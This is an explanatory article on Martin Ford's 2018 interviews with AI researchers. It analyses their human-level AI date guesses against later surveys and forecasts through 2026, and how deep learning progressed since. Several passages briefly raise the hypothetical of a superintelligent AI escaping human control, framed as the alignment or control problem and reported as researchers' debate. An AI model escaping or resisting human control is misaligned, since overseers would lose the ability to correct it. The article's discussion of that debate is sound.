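# Architects of Intelligence: Martin Ford's 2018 interviews with AI researchers on human-level AI and its dangers

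## The book and how the interviews were made

*Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018) is a collection of interviews in which the American writer Martin Ford questions 23 researchers and entrepreneurs about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Ford asked all of them how and when someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the general thinking ability of a person, and whether it would be dangerous. Eighteen guessed at a date, and their guesses averaged 2099. The interviews record what each interviewee was willing to say in print before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Since then some of them, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have publicly changed their minds, while others have hardly changed their views.

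Ford trained as a computer engineer at the University of Michigan, took a business degree at UCLA and founded a software company in Silicon Valley. His first book, *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), argued that automation would eventually leave a large part of the workforce without paid work. *Rise of the Robots* (2015) extended the argument to lawyers, radiologists and other educated workers, and won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year. In 2016 he discussed automation with the White House chief of staff in a live-streamed event. Ford writes on his website, in *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, that the topics included unemployment, basic income and "even the potential threat of superintelligent AI." He also had a business interest in the field, helping the French bank Societe Generale choose companies for an AI and robotics fund that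 began trading two months before *Architects of Intelligence* appeared.

### From conversation to printed page

Ben Renow-Clarke, an acquisitions editor at the book's publisher, Packt, proposed the idea to Ford in late 2017, as Ford recalls in the acknowledgments (p. 530). Ford held the conversations between February and August 2018. Nearly all of them took at least an hour, and some took much longer. Packt's staff transcribed each interview, edited it for clarity, organized the text, and sent it to the interviewee to revise and expand. The book came out in November 2018.

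Ford writes on page 8 of *Architects of Intelligence* that he has "every confidence" the printed words reflect what his interviewees think. That seems fair, since the interviewees had the chance to strike out sentences. Readers can therefore hold them to what was printed, and the interviews are better than remarks made on stage at a conference for comparing a person's views in 2018 and 2026.

It is much worse evidence of how anyone thinks aloud. An outsider cannot tell which passages an interviewee spoke and which he or she wrote in afterwards, or whether a hesitation or a rash number disappeared on the way. The order of the questions may not be the original order either, since Packt's team structured the text as well as cleaning it up. And on the most exposed question of all, the date of AGI, most of those who answered asked Ford to keep their names off the guess, so what they were ready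 to say privately and what they were ready to sign did differ. (The editing did leave some bluntness in. Bengio's reply when Ford asked him for a date, on page 20, begins "You won't be getting that from me.")

### AI in 2018

Almost everything that made AI famous in the 2010s rested on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. These networks are software that loosely imitates the brain. Simple units pass numbers to one another, and training adjusts the strength of each connection until the network gives the right answers. The idea dates from the 1950s, but most researchers had given it up by the end of the 1960s. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun were among the few who kept working on it from the 1980s, until computers were fast enough and data plentiful enough for it to work well. In 2012 a team of Hinton's students in Toronto won the ImageNet contest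 in image recognition by a wide margin, and the large technology companies began to invest heavily. Most of the resulting products used supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as thousands of photographs marked "dog" or "no dog". Ford estimates on page 11 that supervised learning accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications.

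The most celebrated systems learned in another way, through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for success. AlphaGo, from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing only against itself. No comparable system existed for conversation. ChatGPT, which arrived in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and is then trained further to make it useful. The first stage is self-supervised learning, which needs no human labeling because the next word of each sentence is already in the text. Neither "large language model" nor "self-supervised learning" has an entry in the glossary on pages 10 to 13 of *Architects of Intelligence*.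 The closest entry is "unsupervised learning", where Ford writes that a real breakthrough would probably count as one of the biggest events in AI so far. OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models in June 2018, while Ford was still conducting interviews.

### What Ford asked everyone

The conversations were open-ended, but Ford raised three subjects every time, one of which was jobs. His stated view was that automation of routine work would bring rising inequality and quite possibly unemployment for some groups. To explore the subject in more depth, he included James Manyika, then chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, which researches the effect of technology on work.

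Ford also asked about the path to AGI. He treats "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing, and his examples, HAL from *2001* and Mr. Data from *Star Trek*, are both fictional. This leaves open whether the machine must have a body, and whether it must match an average person or an expert in every trade. Kelsey Piper, in a Vox review that Mind Matters (2019) excerpted, observed that the experts disagreed about "even basic definitions", so two who seem to disagree about dates may mean different things by AGI. Ford asked for a 50 percent date, the year by which a person thinks AGI is as likely as not to have been achieved.

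The remaining subject was risk. Ford starts, in his introduction, with hacking, with racial and gender bias in machine learning, and with weapons that choose their own targets. Only then, on page 7, does he come to what he calls a "much more futuristic and speculative danger", the alignment problem. This is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue what people want and remain correctable; several people in the book call it the control problem. Three other terms travel with it:

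- Superintelligence is a machine whose general intellectual ability exceeds that of any human.
- A fast takeoff is a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from human level to far beyond in a short time.
- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future.

Ford interviewed Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who builds no AI systems, to give "adequate and balanced coverage" to the worry that machines far smarter than people could be dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the best-known case for this worry, and without him Ford would have relied mostly on the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell to make it.

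Ford's framing probably affected some of the answers. When he asked Bryan Johnson, the founder of the brain-interface company Kernel, about existential risk, he introduced it as a concern of "people like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" (page 523). This allowed Johnson to respond with opinions of the two men. He praised Bostrom as thoughtful and accused Musk of fear-mongering, but said less about whether a machine could escape control. Ford's framing was, however, broadly in line with his interviewees' views. James Vincent reported in The Verge (2018) that most of them thought the existential question extremely distant compared with economic disruption or automated warfare. Ford still raised it in every interview, including those with people who would not have brought it up themselves.

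### Whom he chose, and whom he left out

Ford picked his interviewees by his own judgment of their prominence. He admits on page 2 of *Architects of Intelligence* that this is "a subjective exercise", but expects that nearly any expert's list would overlap substantially with his. He was probably right about the field as it stood in 2018.

Ford places seven of his 23 interviewees at the forefront of deep learning: Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis. He describes most of the others as agnostics about deep learning, "or perhaps even critics", who saw it as one tool among several. Specialists in the method that would later produce ChatGPT were therefore a minority of the group. Seven interviewees had past or present ties to Google or its parent company Alphabet. Nineteen worked in the United States, though more than half of those came from other countries.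 The other four were Hinton and Bengio in Canada and Hassabis and Bostrom in Britain. None worked in China, although Ford set out to ask whether China might take the lead. Six of the 23 were women, about a quarter, which Ford points out is well above the 12 percent that one study had found among leading machine-learning researchers.

The most consequential gap is OpenAI. Ford interviewed Hassabis, whose company DeepMind he calls the largest and best-funded effort aimed specifically at AGI, but nobody from OpenAI, a younger laboratory with the same aim. Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chairman, appears only as the author of an endorsement on the book's web page. Also absent are Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the students behind the 2012 ImageNet result, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, who left to co-found its rival Anthropic in 2021. Ford more or less explains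 Musk's absence by counting him among the public figures who had weighed in on AI without being experts in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the alignment problem for well over a decade, is not in the book either.

Ford interviewed people who were already eminent in 2018, so the book leaves out some of the people who later did most to overturn its expectations. It would be unfair to blame him for not foreseeing which laboratory would matter most.

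### Reception

The *Financial Times* listed the book among its books of the year for 2018. Journalists who covered it in the week of publication focused on the researchers' disagreements. "This is an unsettled field. It's not like physics," Ford told the news site Axios, which ran the story as *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Evan Ackerman, who reviewed the book for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, thought the areas of disagreement defined the state of AI better than any summary could. Mind Matters' *What Are the “Architects of Intelligence” actually designing?* (2019) quotes his review at length.

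Axios went further and took the disagreement over basics as a sign that AI was still far from maturity. That inference is weak, because researchers can disagree about which approach will work even when one of the approaches is close to succeeding. The disagreement does justify wide uncertainty about whether maturity is near or far.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reviewed the book just over a year later and disclosed that the publisher had sent him a free copy. Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, admits he had been sceptical of anyone who called himself a futurist, but praises Ford as a well-prepared interviewer who knew the field. He was less impressed by the two questions that closed the typical interview. He compared asking for the date of human-level AI to asking someone in the eighteenth century, after the discovery of electricity, when the first microprocessor would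 appear. He also thought it "a bit silly" to worry about a superintelligent system escaping human control, compared with the abuse of existing technology for deepfakes and invasions of privacy. Several interviewees had told Ford much the same.

### Ford's own views since 2018

Ford drew on the interviews for his next book, *Rule of the Robots* (2021), which carried advance praise from three of his interviewees, Russell, Manyika and Judea Pearl. In a chapter on deep learning that *IEEE Spectrum* excerpted, Ford argued that the main engine of progress, building larger networks and feeding them more data, was "beginning to sputter out". He based this partly on cost, quoting Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, who had said in 2019 that a leading experiment might cost seven figures but could never reach nine or ten because nobody could afford it.

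The rest of Ford's case was an experiment by the robotics company Vicarious. Its researchers took a DeepMind system that played the Atari game *Breakout* at a superhuman level and moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and the system's play collapsed. Ford concluded that it recognized only patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle as an object. He thought more layers, faster hardware and more data were "very unlikely" to supply one without fundamental innovations. This was close to the majority opinion among his interviewees, few of whom thought deep learning alone would lead to AGI. The *Breakout* result was a real finding, but it came from a system trained on a single game, so it was weak evidence for a forecast about networks trained on a large share of everything people have written. Ford's argument from cost turned out to be weaker still.

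In an August 2026 essay for In These Times, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, Ford writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025 alone. He calls the advances in large language models astonishing and says many top experts think the industry might reach AGI "within roughly the next five years," though he gives no date of his own. In 2018 he had closed his survey by telling readers who hoped to see a true thinking machine to eat their vegetables, which implied a much longer wait.

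In 2026 Ford still warns of the danger he began with in 2009. In the same essay he argues that AI and robotics will displace so much human labour that a new social contract becomes inevitable. He published an updated edition of *Rise of the Robots* that June. The same month, *Początek końca kapitalizmu?* (2026) ("The beginning of the end of capitalism?"), an article in the Polish business daily *Puls Biznesu*, reported his view that AI could in time undermine the foundations of capitalism, perhaps sooner than people expect. However, according to *Rise of the Robots* (2026), an online feature with the same title as his book, Ford thinks AI will not take most jobs until models can learn on the job, as a new employee does.

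## The survey of when human-level AI will arrive

Ford asked all 23 interviewees for a date for human-level AI. In the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (p. 6), the question begins "What year do you think human-level AI might be achieved," and ends "with a 50 percent probability?" In the appendix (p. 528), Ford says he wanted a date with "at least a 50 percent probability" that AGI "will have been achieved". In neither version does he define human-level AI or tell interviewees whether to allow for wars, bans or a deliberate slowdown.

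Eighteen people answered and five declined. Only two let Ford publish their names with their answers, which were the earliest and latest in the survey. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist then working at Google, said 2029, the date he had been giving for years. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who thought progress was much slower, said 2200.

| Year guessed | Years from 2018 | People |
|---|---|---|
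| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Brooks) |

These estimates are rough. Thirteen of the eighteen are a multiple of ten years from 2018, and three others (2040, 2080 and 2200) are round calendar years. Only 2029 and 2036 don't look rounded. Someone who says "a hundred years" doesn't mean to rule out ninety, so "2118" looks far more exact than the opinion behind it.

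The guesses also fall into two groups. Four people expected AGI by 2040. The other fourteen named years from 2068 onward, spread over more than a century.

### Why 2099 is a poor summary

Ford's arithmetic is correct. The eighteen intervals average 81.4 years, which gives 2099. But the guesses couldn't be earlier than 2018 and had no upper limit, so one extreme answer can make the mean much later but only slightly earlier. If Brooks had said 2500 instead of 2200, the mean would have been 2116.

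The median, which would not have moved, is 75 years, or 2093. The geometric mean is about 62 years, or 2080. It compares guesses by their ratio, so 20 and 40 years differ as much as 80 and 160. That is probably closer to how people think about distant dates.

Averaging these dates, by any method, also leaves out each person's uncertainty. A 50 percent date is the midpoint of a range, so someone who says 2068 also thinks AGI might well come in 2050 or 2100. The larger surveys ask each person for several points on the range, average everyone's probabilities for each year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

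Ford collected only one point on each person's probability distribution, so pooling the forecasts requires assuming the rest. If each interviewee thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it had not arrived already, the pooled probability reaches 50 percent in about 2078, two decades before the printed mean. On the same assumption, this supposedly pessimistic group gave AGI roughly a one in eight chance of arriving by 2027. Both estimates are skewed early, because many interviewees told Ford that an unknown number of hurdles remained, and people who think that would put less probability on the first few years.

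No method of pooling forecasts is clearly right. AI Impacts, a research group that runs and catalogues such surveys, compares several in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analysis expresses very high confidence that showing the range of responses is an improvement, and very low confidence in pooling by medians instead of means. Ford printed every guess, and the full list is more useful than his average.

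### The people who declined

Five of the 23 interviewees gave no date, and their missing answers matter more than the choice of average. The median for all 23 would be 2068 if those five expected AGI very soon and 2118 if they expected it very late. Neither case is likely, but the survey can't rule them out. The mean has no upper bound, since a person who thinks AGI will never arrive has no date to average.

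Many interviewees gave ranges in conversation, but the evidence is too thin to work out who made which anonymous guess. Several people's remarks would fit any of the popular answers, and nobody can be ruled out because the appendix does not list the five who declined to guess. A wrong match would also attribute a forecast to someone who had specifically asked not to have one attributed to them.

### What the guesses cannot test

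Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 50 percent chance happen about half the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but Ford has only one from each person, and all eighteen concern the same event. If AGI arrived in 2035, seventeen of the eighteen dates would be too late, but all seventeen errors would come from a single surprise, which can happen to a group of sensible forecasters. Similarly, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2029, that would not refute Kurzweil's answer, because Ford's question was about even odds.

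If AGI arrived early, that would still be evidence about which forecaster to trust. On the constant-chance assumption above, a 50 percent date of 2029 implies a 43 percent chance of AGI by 2027, and a 50 percent date of 2200 implies about 3 percent. Arrival by then would therefore be about thirteen times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

### Did other surveys really say 2040 to 2050?

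Ford calls his group's average "quite pessimistic" on page 529, because the results of most other surveys "cluster in the 2040 to 2050 range". He refers readers to the AI Impacts website for a list of these surveys. He adds that most of them had many more participants and that some may have included people from outside AI research.

The range Ford gives matches one well-known survey almost exactly. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results of a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. (Ford also interviewed Bostrom.) Their typical respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050. The median for all the groups together was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave very late dates. So Ford was comparing his own mean with other people's medians. His interviewees' mean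 was 18 years later than the mean for Müller and Bostrom's respondents, rather than fifty or sixty.

The 2012–13 respondents were also an unusual group. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who looked into them for a survey of his own, notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 who answered came from the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who work on AGI presumably think it is achievable. The bar for human-level AI was also fairly low, since a machine had to perform most human professions only as well as a typical person.

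Walsh asked a larger and more conventional set of specialists much the same question. The median answer was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists. He also asked readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, and their median was 2039, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). It was therefore reasonable for Ford to suspect that outsiders had made some surveys look more optimistic.

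The best check on Ford's claim is a survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Those who replied gave a 50% chance that within 45 years (by 2061) unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

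That is a much harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which probably explains some of the difference in dates. The two big surveys closest in time to Ford's interviews, both available before he began, put AGI at least a decade later than the cluster he described. His interviewees' guesses were later still, with a median of 2093. The gap is about 30 years, but pooling these guesses the way Grace's team pooled theirs might cut it to under 20.

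### How much the wording matters

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Each time, they asked most people when machines would reach human-level performance at every *task*, and asked the rest when machines would reach it in every *occupation*, meaning that they could do any job better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and restates the earlier ones.

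| Survey run in | Respondents | Even odds: every task | Even odds: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks adds about 70 years or more to the forecast each time, even though jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents may have become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines could do the work.

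Ford's phrase "human-level AI" allows both readings, so some of his interviewees may well have been predicting when a machine would reason well, and others when one could also fix a boiler. His mean of 2099 falls almost exactly halfway between the two answers from 2016, but this is a coincidence.

The wording of the question has a smaller effect, though still a large one. Half of Grace's respondents had to name the year by which the probability would reach a given level, as Ford's interviewees did. The other half had to give the probability for a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first produced a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. Ford used the version that tends to produce earlier dates. His interviewees still gave late dates, and might have given even later ones if he had asked the other question.

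In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's date, so it gives no support to the idea that eminent people are more cautious than ordinary researchers. Where people had studied did predict their dates. The median was 76 years for researchers with first degrees from American universities and 28 years for those with first degrees from Chinese universities. The median in Ford's survey was 75 years, and nineteen of his interviewees worked in the United States. The comparison is loose, because many of them had grown up and studied elsewhere, but the "very elite" group that Ford describes on page 529 gave about the answer one would expect from American-trained machine-learning researchers of the time.

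### From 2019 to the newest survey

Expert opinion moved very little for several years after Ford's interviews. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and again found even odds of human-level AI by about 2060. It also resurveyed a small panel from the 2016 survey. The panel's even-odds date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. In the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, the date was again 2060. A year later, after the release, it was 13 years earlier.

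Ford's forecasts therefore date from the middle of a long period when AI kept improving but forecasts of AGI hardly changed. Like many other forecasters, his interviewees failed to anticipate what followed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent expert survey, from spring 2026. The respondents were a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The survey defined AGI far more carefully than Ford did. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

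The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The headline date of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century, so it is not quite a 50 percent date in Ford's sense. Including that chance moves the 50 percent date to roughly 2057. Both dates also refer to when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be years after such a machine is already in use.

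In the spring of 2026, the typical expert still expected to wait about three decades for human-level AI, under a definition that didn't require a body. That date is about 35 years earlier than the median guess in Ford's survey, but much later than the most alarmed forecasters now predict.

The panel probably underestimates how fast AI will progress. In the same survey, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier study of past forecasts, which the institute summarizes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress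 on three well-known AI tests.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and reached a similar verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. People who underestimated test scores may still be right about AGI, since a model can do well on tests and still lack something important, but their record suggests moving their AGI dates earlier.

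### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, published much shorter forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones in place of AGI:

- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
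- A "top-expert-dominating" AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

All of them expect the first in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI soonest of the group.

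They then projected the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. One projection extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI could carry out at each level of automation, and gives late 2027. Another extends staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median was February 2027.

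The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them depend on the same few months of evidence from one company. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result. Their forecast has also changed very quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Forecasters should change their minds when they see a result to which their model gave a very low probability, so the jump is not a fault in itself, but it shows how much the new forecast depends on METR's estimate, for which METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

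Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the change is in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without something close to one. He notes that many people remain sceptical of the whole idea.

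These forecasters chose to specialize in AI timelines, just as Müller and Bostrom's largest group had chosen to attend an AGI conference, and such people tend to expect AGI early. This effect can be strong. In another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But people who predicted early dates have lately been more accurate, so their enthusiasm is a weak reason to ignore them.

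### Which of the eighteen guesses are in doubt

None of the dates has passed, so none has been proven wrong. But someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2118 also implies that it is very unlikely in the next few years, and that can already look wrong.

If AGI means a machine that can do the work people do at a computer, the fourteen guesses of 2068 and later are in serious doubt. On the constant-chance assumption, a 50 percent date of 2068 implied only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and a date of 2118 implied 7 percent. The AI Futures Project now gives something more demanding than human-level AI a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028. Even if the true chance is half that, the late guesses implied far too low a chance of an early arrival. The four guesses from 2029 to 2040 hold up better, though they may also be too late.

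Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the middle of the list. They imply even odds of AGI by about a decade before 2068, a small difference for guesses this rough. But the experts also give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, so the nine guesses of 2098 and later look too late even by their estimates.

The late dates are easier to defend if AGI must also have a capable body. In 2023 the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey expected machines to need another 17 years to wire a new house. They put the automation of every occupation at 2116, close to the 2118 that three of Ford's interviewees chose. That forecast is three years old, and the same researchers predicted many other advances too late. But it concerns machines that can also do physical work, unlike the one the AI Futures Project expects next year, and it is unclear from Ford's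 question which kind any of the eighteen interviewees who gave dates had in mind.

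## What the researchers said was still missing, and what has been built since

Most of the interviewees who expected a long wait for human-level AI named things that people could do and machines couldn't, and allowed extra time for problems nobody had noticed yet. To explain this, Yoshua Bengio compared researchers to people near the top of a hill who can see other hills behind it but can't tell how many there are. He credited the image to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist (*Architects of Intelligence*, p. 20).

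The researchers' lists of what was missing overlapped. In the table, "fell" means that machines now have the missing ability. "Bypassed" means that machines now do the work that seemed to need the ability, although nobody solved the problem as the interviewee had posed it.

| Missing in 2018 | Among those who named it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | Bengio, LeCun, Ng, Bostrom | Fell for text, only partly for vision |
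| Learning from what it reads | Russell, Hassabis, Marcus | Bypassed |
| Planning over long periods | Russell, Bostrom | Bypassed for computer work, open for robots |
| Cause and effect | Bengio, Bostrom, Pearl, Ng | Disputed |
| Transfer to new tasks | Hassabis, Ng | Fell on the main test of it |
| Built-in structure or symbols | Marcus, Pearl | Disputed |

### Learning without labels

Supervised systems needed people to label their training examples, possibly hundreds of millions of them (p. 18). Children need very little such labeling. Nick Bostrom pointed out that explicit instruction supplies only a small fraction of what an adult knows (p. 108). The rest comes from watching and from trial and error, as when toddlers bang objects together.

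LeCun gave the fullest account of the problem (pp. 125–130). A baby spends its first months mostly watching, and learns that the world has three dimensions, that objects fall, and that hidden things still exist. LeCun called this self-supervised learning, and he thought it explained why people learn later skills so quickly. A person can learn to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, because she can already predict what will happen if she steers towards a cliff. A machine that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff 10,000 times. LeCun wanted machines to build a predictive model of the world first, perhaps from YouTube videos, and then learn particular tasks. He guessed that this breakthrough would take about ten years to arrive and have practical effects, and he expected more obstacles after it.

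When Ford asked Geoffrey Hinton whether deep learning still relied on labelled data, Hinton replied that it depended on what counts as a label (pp. 86–87). Somebody has to add the word "cat" to a picture of a cat, but when a system learns to predict the next word in a text, that word is the label. Ordinary supervised methods therefore work on text that nobody has labelled. Hinton was making a point about terminology, not a forecast, but engineers went on to train large language models this way.

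### How next-word prediction became the large language model

The method was already old. Hinton recalled that Bengio had trained a network on real text to predict each word from the few words before it (p. 75). Hinton put this in the early 1990s, while Bengio dated the underlying work to around 1999. The network represented each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusted the lists until words with similar meanings had similar lists. Bengio told Ford that the method "didn't really catch on at the time" (p. 26).

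A large language model does the same exercise on a vastly larger scale:

1. Software cuts a huge body of text into words and fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next fragment a probability.
3. The training program looks up the fragment that really came next and works out a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A probability of 50 percent costs 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent costs 4.6.
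4. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each connection in the network contributed to the penalty, and the program adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.
5. The program repeats this across the whole body of text.

The network learns grammar, chemistry and arithmetic because knowing them reduces the penalty, even though none of these steps is specific to those subjects. For example, being able to solve a problem helps the network predict the last line of a worked solution.

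This went surprisingly far with more text and bigger networks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, recounts that a network design called the Transformer appeared in 2017. Results then kept improving from 2019 to 2024 as companies added data and computing power, with no further change to the architecture. The Transformer depends on attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh the relevance of each earlier word. Bengio had told Ford that attention was central to machine translation (p. 22).

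Companies then trained these raw predictors on examples and ratings of good answers, which turned them into usable assistants. After researchers found in 2022 that models reason better when they write out intermediate steps, reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, also came back into use. LeCun had told Ford that trial and error suits games, where a machine can try as often as it likes (p. 125). A model can likewise attempt a mathematics problem or a program as often as it likes, and software rewards the attempts that work.

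The shortage of labels therefore stopped being the main obstacle well within LeCun's ten years, but engineers got past it largely by using text. LeCun had wanted machines to learn about the physical world by watching it. He thought language was secondary, and gave the example of orangutans, which he considered almost as smart as people even though they have no language (p. 129). Bengio also doubted that a machine could learn the meaning of words from reading alone (p. 19). Both underestimated how much a machine could learn from text, though today's models still handle images less reliably than text.

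### Reading a chemistry textbook

Stuart Russell thought that many of the parts needed for AGI already existed. Programs could use logic to represent knowledge and reason with it, and the missing piece was a way to turn ordinary sentences into structures that those programs could use. As a test, he proposed that a machine read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple choice, showing its derivations (p. 51). It should then be able to do the same with physics and biology.

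Language models work without the piece Russell said was missing, a way to translate a textbook into logic for a separate program to work on. They store what they have learned as connection strengths and reason by writing.

In mathematics, this method now passes a harder test than Russell's, because software can check every step of a derivation and reject any argument with a gap, so a model cannot pass by guessing the final line. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) list formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as recent examples of what AI can do at its best. Outside mathematics, *ARC-AGI-3* mentions an automated system, described by Steve Hsu in late 2025, that discovered a new result in quantum physics.

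But Russell's test also required the machine to learn the subject from the book. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of chemistry before anyone gives it a textbook. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current systems can automate a field only if their training covered it well and software can check exactly whether an answer is right. People can reason about subjects they hardly know. If the foundation is right, passing an exam is weaker evidence of a machine's ability than of a student's.

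Models also sometimes answer from memory instead of reading the question carefully. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Some models, mostly small ones, worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different one.

### Planning more than thirty moves ahead

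AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead, which is plenty for chess, but Russell explained why the same lookahead would be useless for a robot (p. 52). Typing one paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles, so 30 steps would cover only a few milliseconds. People manage by planning in layers. For example, they decide to fly to Paris tomorrow and work out the details later, without thinking about individual muscles. Russell said nobody understood how a machine could construct the higher layers of a plan for itself.

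Language models probably learned those layers from human writing. Recipes, repair manuals and project plans describe work at different levels of detail, and a model that has learned to predict them can divide a job into parts and do each one. METR's three-hour result for Anthropic's Mythos model shows roughly how far this now goes on software tasks.

Groups of models can sustain much larger projects. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if the central idea came from a person, the agents still had to complete a very long argument.

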